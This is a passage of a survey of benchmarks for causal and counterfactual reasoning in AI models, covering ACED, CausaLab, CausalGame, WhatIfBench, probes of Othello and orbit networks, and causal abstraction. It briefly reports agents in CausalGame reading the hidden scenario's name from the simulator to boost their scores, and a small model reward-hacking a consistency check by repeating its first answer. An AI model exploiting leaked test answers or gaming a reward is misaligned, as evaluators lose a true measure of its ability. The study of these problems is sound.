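The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and the right direction to move it. Their failed answers mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus often went wrong earlier, by not testing a lever or by moving it in the wrong direction. In some worlds, the correlations suggest that wrong direction. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation.

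Repairing a system without explaining it is weak evidence that a model grasps the mechanism. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. It fixed 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. Trusting correlations blindly fails on the nine structures, but using them as a list of things to try is enough to fix about half of the worlds. The procedure gives no good account of the mechanism, so the separate explanation score is better than the repair score at telling it apart from an agent that understands the system. Worlds with two separate causes or a subgroup that needs its own treatment are also better tests, because the procedure solved none of them, although the agents rarely solve them either so far.

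### Good results without the right mechanism

Other recent benchmarks also score predictions separately from explanations. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents study one artificial crystal and predict the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same equations. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of frequencies correctly, but its F1 score for identifying causal links was 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

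The agent can predict frequency accurately despite its low link score because it sees every other property of the second crystal. It needs only the equation for frequency, which an ordinary regression may supply in a linear system, and not the rest of the causal structure. The low link score also partly reflects the data, since observations alone generally can't determine the direction of every link. For the prediction to test the whole mechanism, the tester would have to change one property of the second crystal and hide the properties it affects.

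Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller GPT-5 mini a good sequence of experiments that it had not chosen. In systems with four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its link score fell. They conclude that ready-made experiments help an agent fit the target equation but don't replace the structural information it gets by choosing its own. This is consistent with the finding that well-controlled data help, since that test was about identifying the direct causes of one outcome, not recovering every link in the system.

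*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds misleading records by having agents design drones but showing them damage reports only from drones that return. In some scenarios a working antenna attracts enemy fire, so most survivors have broken antennas, and an agent that responds by strengthening the antenna loses more drones. The best of 30 models achieved a survival rate of 68%, compared with 52% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible ones. Language models graded the sessions and gave only 5–7% of them credit for causal reasoning, but the graders agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact percentage is uncertain. In the harder family of scenarios, even the two sessions that reached the best survival rates earned no credit.

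The game also revealed a risk peculiar to artificial systems, that agents may find the answers stored in the software. Some agents found the name of the hidden scenario in the simulator's interface, and one inferred from it that conditions would change before the final test. On trials where the name leaked, access to it raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers removed the name before collecting their main results.

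### Are these failures of causal reasoning?

An agent may fail to find a mechanism because it loses track of its results. In ACED, each turn shows the agent only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues supplied the full history instead, Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Opus's pass rate from 17% to 30%. The researchers say they can't tell from their trace whether a failure comes from causal reasoning, statistics or search.

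Agents also stop experimenting too soon. In *CausaLab*, they used only about half of the available experiments in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Requiring one check of the hypothesis against those data raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 48% to 60%. Giving models statistical tools has had mixed effects. Basic tools helped several model families considerably in Liu and colleagues' tests, but Deb and colleagues found that models with such tools ran fewer interventions and recovered the causal structure no better.

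Before attributing an agent's failure to poor causal reasoning, a tester should supply the other things the task requires, one at a time and on the same systems: a complete record, a calculator or search program, a prompt to check the answer, and finally the experiments. If the agent still gets the mechanism wrong, poor record-keeping or weak search is a less likely explanation.

The systems are also small and simplified. ReplaySCM has at most ten variables, no noise in its formulas and no unrecorded causes. ACED hides some causes and adds noise, but leaves out measurement error and changes over time. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes imperfect observations and also tests whether a model abstains when it should. These simplifications make success weaker evidence of how a model would do in real research, where nobody supplies a list of the relevant variables, but they make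 failure more informative in one respect, because messy data can't explain why the model missed a mechanism.

Random roles stop an agent from reciting what it knows, but they can also penalize it for starting from what is known about plants, as a good scientist in a real greenhouse would. ACED's realistic names encourage that approach, so an agent may waste several of its 15 experiments on controls that would matter in a real greenhouse but do nothing in this one. Meaningless names avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which knowledge of the subject narrows the search without giving away the answer. Until somebody tests agents on such worlds, a low ACED score is only weak evidence about how well an agent would investigate a system it has read about.

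## Testing with counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question is about one particular case, such as whether a severely ill patient who recovered with the hospital's drug would have recovered without it. This differs from the interventions in ReplaySCM and the other artificial systems, which are about what happens in general when somebody changes a variable.

### The three steps

In the hospital's SCM, a patient recovers if U_R, the random number that stands for unrecorded factors, is below 0.8 + 0.1T − 0.5S. For a severe patient, this threshold is 0.4 with treatment and 0.3 without. The answer takes three steps:

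1. Infer her hidden conditions from what happened. She recovered with treatment, so her U_R was below 0.4, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4.
2. Change one thing. Set T to 0 and leave the rest as it was, including her U_R.
3. Recompute the outcome. She now recovers only if her U_R is below 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

That is well above the 0.3 for untreated severe patients in general, because her recovery rules out the highest values of U_R. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) states the distinction formally. An intervention replaces one of the model's equations, evidence about a particular case changes the probabilities of the noise terms, and a counterfactual needs both.

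### Why experiments do not settle the answer

The figure of 0.75 depends on how the noise enters the equations. Here are three mechanisms that could govern recovery in severe patients:

- Shared luck: one number decides both outcomes in the same direction. A patient recovers with treatment if U < 0.4 and without it if U < 0.3. This is the SCM above.
- Separate luck: two unrelated numbers decide. A patient recovers with treatment if U₁ < 0.4 and without it if U₂ < 0.3.
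- Opposite luck: the drug suits exactly the people who would do badly without it. A patient recovers with treatment if U < 0.4 and without it if U > 0.7.

| Of 100 severe patients | Shared luck | Separate luck | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Recover only if untreated | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Recover either way | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Never recover | 60 | 42 | 30 |
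| Chance that a patient who recovered with treatment would have recovered without it | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under each of these mechanisms, 40% of severe patients recover with treatment and 30% without. A trial of any size would give the same results for all of them, because researchers see each patient's outcome with the drug or without it, never both. This is an example of the gap between experiments and counterfactuals that the causal hierarchy theorem describes.

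We can still put limits on the answer. We call a patient "saved" if she recovers only with treatment and "harmed" if she recovers only without it. The share saved minus the share harmed must equal the treatment's effect, 0.10. Among severe patients, the share saved can be at most 0.40, since only 40% recover with treatment. Among mild patients, it can be at most 0.20, since 80% recover without it. Half the patients are severe, so the share of all patients whom treatment would save is between 0.10 and 0.30. It is 0.10 only if treatment never harms a patient. If it is 0.30, treatment would prevent recovery in a fifth of patients. Recording more about each patient can narrow this range, but adding more patients can't. Without data on severity, for example, the upper limit would be 0.45.

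This limits what a tester can score. A tester who marks 0.75 as the only correct answer for the severe patient is assuming that the drug never harms severe patients. If the question states the equations, that assumption is explicit and there is one correct answer. If the question gives only trial results, the correct answer is a range from 0 to 0.75. A model that replies "0.9" is then wrong whatever the mechanism, but one that replies "0.3" may have assumed that the patient's outcomes with and without the drug are independent.

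Researchers use "counterfactual" for several kinds of test that treat this problem very differently. Some consist of formal questions about a structural causal model (SCM) that the tester supplies. Others change the rules of a familiar task, for example by requiring addition in base 9. Still others use open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, for which nobody knows the full mechanism.

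### Formal questions about a given mechanism

Formal questions have definite answers, but many let a model skip the first step, which is to infer the relevant conditions. If a question states all of those conditions and then asks what would happen with a different input, the model can just rerun the calculation. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier tests had this flaw and therefore tested only interventions.

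One test uses short computer programs with a hidden value. In one of these, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. The program returns r − x if x is 15 or less. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. The model is told that a run with x = 10 returned −4 and must work out what the same run would have returned with x = 20. Since r must have been 6, the answer is 120. In the interventional version of the question, the model is told that r is 6. In some programs, several hidden values fit the observed output, and the model must then list every possible answer.

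Strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate when they had to infer the hidden value. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model listed exactly the right answers. The last three rows are for one small open model, before and after training on programs with simple branches.

| | Simple branches | Longer branches | Three hidden values | Loops |
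|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76 | 90 | 42 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 59 | 59 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| Trained to imitate worked solutions | 59 | 42 | 23 | 2 |
| Trained by reward for correct answers | 68 | 58 | 36 | 8 |

Imitation and training by reward worked about equally well on simple branches, so a tester who used only those would have missed the difference between them. Only training by reward helped on loops, which neither kind of training had covered, though accuracy there remained very low. It was also the only one that carried over to word problems with a hidden quantity.

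The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence of a failure to grasp counterfactuals than it looks. Inferring r means running a program backwards, which takes more work than running it forwards, and a model can understand the task but still make a mistake. When Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written reasoning, the reward-trained models usually followed the right steps but often miscalculated on the harder programs. Some other errors were clearer failures of method, such as assuming that r was 3 because the problem looked too complicated. Trying every possible hidden value is a good way to carry out the first step when there are only seven, though the researchers list it as a failure.

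Results on other formal questions likewise depend on the procedure a model follows. *CounterBench* (2025) presents a set of counterfactual questions about stated causal structures and reports that GPT-4o averaged 89.8% on them using a reasoning method supplied by the benchmark's creators. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 77% to 86% for six much newer models. Since the questions supply the mechanism, a high score is evidence that a model can work with a mechanism, but not that it could have found one.

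### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A model that has learned how addition works should be able to add in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. One that has mostly memorized sums from its training text should do much worse. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tests on this idea. They had models judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with unusual tuning, and run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.

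Some items in such a test don't discriminate. The sum 12 + 34 is 46 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignores the instruction to use base 9 still gets it right. The sum 35 + 48 is 84 in base 9 but 83 in base 10, so it distinguishes a model that adds in base 9 from one that adds in base 10.

A model might also fail because it didn't understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler check for each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, for example, the number after 8 is 10. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

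| Base | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 82 | 23 | 100 | 38 | 63 |
| Naming the next number | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

GPT-4 mostly understood base 9 but still couldn't add in it. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because base 9 is no harder than base 8. But programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so those probably appear more often in training text. With step-by-step reasoning and 16 worked examples, accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%, which suggests that GPT-4 had some general ability that it didn't apply unprompted. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They tested models from early 2023, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

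These tasks test whether a procedure generalises to a new rule. They are not counterfactuals in the sense of the three steps, because they involve no particular case and nothing hidden to infer. A correct answer can also come from a different procedure than the tester had in mind. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the sum back. In base 9, the same method solves 35 + 48 by adding 32 and 44 to get 76, then writing 76 as 84. A model that does this has learned to convert between bases, but it may still be able to add only in base 10.

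### Premises that contradict known facts

Later tests changed facts instead of rules. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

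GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes, each with a premise they were told to accept as true. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, both models scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples improved its accuracy a great deal when the premise added new information, but only slightly when the premise contradicted common knowledge.

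Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models often fall back on stored facts. But a model that always did so would score zero, not 50%, if every question had one answer under the premise and the opposite answer in reality. The researchers describe the answers as swinging between the premise and stored facts, which would produce a score in the middle, but so would ambiguous questions. In one of their examples, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. Following the chain gives "yes", but someone who remembers that too much water kills a cactus could reasonably say "no". The premise changes one link and leaves the reader to guess which other facts still hold. The Paris question is ambiguous in the same way, since an Italian Paris might never have hosted the French exhibition for which Eiffel built his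 tower.

A model can also get the Paris question right by using a shortcut. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial network of facts, then trained them further to answer questions with altered premises. The transformers quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned last. That gives "Italy" for the Paris question, but also "Canada" when the premise moves New York to Canada and the question is still about the Eiffel Tower. The transformers never did well on questions with irrelevant premises like this one, although such questions made up a third of their further training. When the researchers mixed altered premises into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question. So transformers of this design can learn when to apply a premise, and the difficulty came from adding that skill after the original training.

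Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, removed the ambiguity by putting the altered facts in a database. They took real records of football players, clubs and countries and made a second version with false details, such as birthplaces, stadiums and capitals. They told the models to use only the tables provided, then compared accuracy on 214 matched pairs of questions.

| | Real facts | Altered facts |
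|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reading one entry | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, linking several tables | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning about dates across tables | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reasoning about dates across tables | 95% | 89% |

GPT-5.4 Mini reliably repeated a false fact when that was all a question required, but its accuracy fell when it had to apply the fact over several steps. Wang and Liu found that many of the explanations for the wrong answers relied on real-world knowledge, but they haven't yet counted how many wrong answers match the real facts, which would help distinguish a return to known facts from ordinary mistakes. The samples are also small. The 19-point drop on questions about dates amounts to 14 questions out of 74.

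A model that ignores a false premise may still grasp the mechanism. A tester can check by asking the same question about invented places and supplying all the facts. If the model succeeds there but fails on the question about Paris, the failure comes from the conflict between the premise and what the model learned in training, rather than from an inability to follow the causal chain.

### Undoing a change

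All these tests need an answer key, and writing one for every possible change to a question is impractical. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that does without one, which they call double counterfactual consistency:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It makes a change to the question and answers the new version.
3. It undoes the change and answers again.
4. The tester checks whether the first and last answers match.

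In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. The model's answer for the number of OLED sets was 25. It then generated a variant in which a promotion sold five more smart TVs with the total unchanged, and its answer was 20. When it removed the promotion, its answer returned to 25, so it passed. On another question, about a child's toys, the model changed the total number of toys, then altered the number of stuffed animals to reverse that change. Its first answer was 14 and its last was 16, so it failed.

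A model can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test doesn't check the prediction under treatment. For example, the associational predictor trained on the hospital's raw records predicts a recovery rate of 0.70 for untreated patients, 0.50 if they get the treatment, and 0.70 again if the hospital then withdraws it. These predictions are consistent with each other, but they imply that the drug lowers the recovery rate when it actually raises it.

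The first and last answers can also be wrong. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Randolph is 55 and Sydney is 50. Randolph will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and otherwise the model should give his age as 0. The correct answer is 0, but the model answered 55, then "cannot be determined", then 55, and never undid the change. The researchers had deliberately trained this small model for too long with consistency as the reward, and it had learned to repeat its first answer. They suggest running the three steps separately, so that the first answer isn't in the model's input when it gives the last. That prevents copying, but the hospital predictor would still pass.

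The check also doesn't test the difficult part of a counterfactual, which is inferring hidden conditions from an outcome, because the original question usually states everything relevant.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On school arithmetic problems, most were correct more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign of memorised answers. It could also mean that small models are bad at inventing a change and reversing it exactly, as in the toy question. On problems about reading code, consistency was generally higher than accuracy, so some consistent answers were presumably wrong. The check was more useful as a filter. When the researchers discarded inconsistent attempts and had the models try again, most models became more accurate on altered arithmetic problems, but results on altered code were mixed.

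### Open "what if" questions

*The Illusion of What If*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions with no single right answer. They collected candidate questions from websites such as Quora and an alternate history forum, and kept about a third. The final set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that combine the two. Models answer in ordinary prose.

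GPT-5.4 then gives each answer two scores. For the process score, it breaks the answer into claims, lists the causal links between them, and checks whether the answer explicitly states each link. The score is the percentage of links that pass. For the rubric score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two.

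| | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The process score doesn't measure whether a causal link is true in the real world, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers that if sailors had jammed every barometer in 1850, the seas would have been calmer, because a falling needle causes storms. The answer states the link clearly and in the right order, so it could get full marks for process. The grader's instructions also forbid accepting a link based on outside knowledge. The answer might lose rubric marks for the error, but the rubric counts for only half of the total score.

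The process score also seems to depend on how a model writes. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its overall process score hardly changed, but its score fell 9 points on science and rose 11 on history and society. The prompt seems unlikely to have made the model worse at science and better at history and society.

GPT-5.5 came first when another GPT model judged the answers, which could reflect favouritism. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the answers again. The ranking was the same and GPT-5.5's score rose slightly to 65.06, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lead. Both judges may still give higher scores to answers that spell out every connection.

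Answers with a final score below 60 often drifted from the counterfactual premise. This happened in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and in 30% to 39% of those from the other five models. An open question gives a model many chances to revert to real-world assumptions, which the rubric penalises. The rate of drift is more informative than the total score about whether models can keep to a premise.

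The ranking of the six models on WhatIfBench has a rank correlation of 0.94 with a general index of AI ability, compared with 0.37 for *CounterBench*. Wang and colleagues treat this as a strength of the benchmark, but it is a reason for caution when testing causal understanding, because a model that is simply better at writing thorough answers would also score higher. In a stricter test, an expert could mark each causal link as true or false, using only the scientific questions whose main consequences follow from known physics, since nobody could write such an answer key for the historical questions.

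## Testing how a model learns related tasks and what it computes inside

Even good answers don't show how a model arrived at them. Researchers who can train the model further or look inside it can also test how it generalises from a few examples of a related task, or alter its internal state and check whether the output changes as the mechanism implies.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others. This preference is its inductive bias. A physicist who saw a few values of an unfamiliar quantity for some planets would try to relate it to their masses, positions and velocities. If a model has the same world model as the physicist, it should generalise in a similar way.

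Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test, the inductive bias probe:

1. State the world model as a rule that assigns each input to a state. In a board game, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board.
2. Make up a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the state. For example, toss a coin for each board, and give the result as a label to every list of moves that leads to that board.
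3. Fine-tune the model on this dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Record its predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with many made-up datasets, starting from the original model each time.

No single prediction is right or wrong, because the coin for an unlabelled board could have landed either way. But two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction. The first measure, R-IB ("respecting state"), depends on how often predictions agree for two inputs in the same state. The second, D-IB ("distinguishing state"), depends on how often they differ for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With fair coins, predictions for different states should differ half the time, so a suitable scaling is:

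- R-IB = 2 × (share of same-state pairs that agree) − 1
- D-IB = 2 × (share of different-state pairs that differ)

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and takes steps right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. One model generalises by position and another by the last step. The table shows their predictions for the three sequences after fine-tuning on four datasets, one for each way the two coins can land.

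| Coins for positions 2 and 3 | By position: R, RRL, RR | By last step: R, RRL, RR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The first model always gives R and RRL the same prediction and gives RR a different prediction half the time, so it scores 1 on both measures. The second model gives R and RRL the same prediction only half the time, so its R-IB is 0. It never gives R and RR different predictions, and it gives RRL and RR different predictions half the time, so its D-IB is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. A tester needs both measures because a model that always gave the same answer would have a perfect R-IB, and one that guessed at random would have a perfect D-IB.

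Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on a line with five positions and on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They first trained networks to predict the next move, and at least 99% of the networks' top choices were legal. The table compares the trained networks with networks of the same design without this training. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time.

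| | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Learning to play legal Othello moves did not make the transformer rely more on the board when generalising. It seems to have grouped boards partly by which moves they allow. Its D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This fits the training task, because a network that only has to predict legal moves can ignore any other difference between two boards.

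These scores don't show that the network lacked useful information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained the same transformer to say which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one with no earlier training on the game. Coin-toss labels have no pattern from one board to the next, so the probe tests only whether a network treats different sequences of moves that lead to the same board as equivalent. Counting discs is a more natural task. Across the researchers' networks, a summary of the two measures correlated with performance on three such tasks at between 0.46 and 0.97, so the probe predicts how well a network will transfer more reliably in some cases than in others.

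### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

The same team's main example comes from astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also gives quantities that an ellipse can't, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

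Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The data contained 20 billion tokens, the units the network reads. The model's predicted positions in new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, but such accuracy on held-out data cannot show that a model has learned the mechanism.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so it did not depend on distance.

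As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that averages the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search was able to find it.

But this control had an advantage because it received the planet's mass as an input. The network could hardly have worked out that mass from the orbit, since a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. Two other details help to answer this objection. For our solar system, the researchers had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which takes its mass out of the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements should reveal both masses, and the formula search gave a force proportional to m₁ / eʳ.

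An appendix reports tests of three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the size of the force at 10 of them. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor.

Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three models. Within one system only the distance changes, so force × r² is the same at all ten points, and testing the law would have shown that it fit. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not say that they were forces. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models failed to recognise a force without a label, but it doesn't show that they couldn't use the law when asked to. It is also too small and too old to show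 much about the models of late 2026.

### What changed when the set-up changed

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each spatial axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to compute r, let alone 1/r².

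They therefore trained new networks on coordinates entered as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors built up as a network worked from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this by making the networks learn to correct errors.

The last change was to how many past positions the network could see. For small time steps of length Δt, Newton's law implies roughly

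next position = 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, and hence the force, to predict the next one, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The table shows how accurately (R²) a linear formula could recover each quantity from the networks' internal states.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
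|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by forecasting accuracy would have picked the one that represents forces less precisely.

These results show that the original failure came from a particular set-up and is not a limit of transformers in general. But Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and two positions were enough only because every sun in their data had the same mass. With suns of different masses, as in the original study, the network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also only read the force from the network's internal state, and did not change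 that state to see whether the predicted planet would move differently.

### Reading a state and changing it

Unlike Vafa's test, a "probe" in interpretability research (the study of what networks compute inside) is usually a small model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an output. An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the variable, but the network may not use that information, just as the barometer's needle carries information about air pressure but has no effect on the storm. To find out whether the network uses the variable, researchers have to change the activations and check that the output changes accordingly.

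Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran an early test with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or the board, and its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained another network on data that left out every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result. Two-layer probes of the trained network's activations misread as few as 1.7% of the board's squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

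Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They concluded that the internal board could control which moves the network predicted.

Their linear probes had misread more than 20% of squares. Later researchers got much better results by describing each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports an intervention that adds a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that linear probes read about 75% of squares correctly with black and white, but up to 99.5% with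 "mine" and "yours". A weak probe result may therefore mean only that the tester described the state in the wrong terms.

Hazineh and colleagues also found clear cases of information that was present but unused. Probes were most accurate in the last two of their network's eight layers, yet changing the board representation there did not affect the next move. Changing it in the middle layers did, especially early in the game. The network had probably finished using the board by the last layers, so a failed intervention at one layer doesn't prove that a variable has no role anywhere. Probes could also read the board in a network with only one layer, which usually played legal moves, but the researchers found no sign that it used the board to choose them.

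The successful interventions are compatible with Othello networks' low scores on the inductive bias probe. A network can use its internal board to work out legal moves and still not rely on it when it learns something new from 100 examples.

### Swapping part of a computation

Researchers can also test a network for a whole algorithm instead of a single variable. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if their variables can be mapped to each other so that matching interventions on the two have the same effects.

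Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, so that the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 if not
- B₂ = 1 if the second pair matches, and 0 if not
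- Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂

Here is a simplified version of their network for this task, in which each object is a 0 or a 1:

- p = |x₁ − x₂|
- q = |x₃ − x₄|
- output = |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q), where zero or less means "yes"

The hypothesis is that p plays the role of B₁ and q plays the role of B₂. An *interchange intervention* tests this by copying part of the network's state from one input to another:

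1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so p = 0 and q = 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no".
2. Run it on a source input, 1, 0, 0, 0, for which p = 1.
3. Run the base input again, but with p = 1 copied from the source. The output is now 0 − 1.98 = −1.98, or "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. B₁ is 0, from the source, and B₂ is still 0, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

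Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

If the network also had a unit that recorded whether the first pair matches but had no connection to the output, a probe would read B₁ from it perfectly. Swapping the unit's value would never change the network's output, but the algorithm's answer changes whenever the base and source differ in B₁. With random inputs they differ half the time, so the unit would score 50%. A score of 50% on this task is therefore no evidence that a unit affects the output.

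Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own unit. In earlier experiments on a network that had learned this task, Geiger and his co-workers could not find groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They succeeded when they rotated the activations onto new axes and swapped a coordinate along one of them. The method, *distributed alignment search*, trains the rotation so that the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study with making it practical for large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used it to study Llama, Meta's open language model, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

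### When the mapping does the work

Because researchers train the mapping to make the swaps succeed, a sufficiently flexible mapping might produce the algorithm's answers whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen if nobody limits the mapping. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it:

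- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps all the information in the input.
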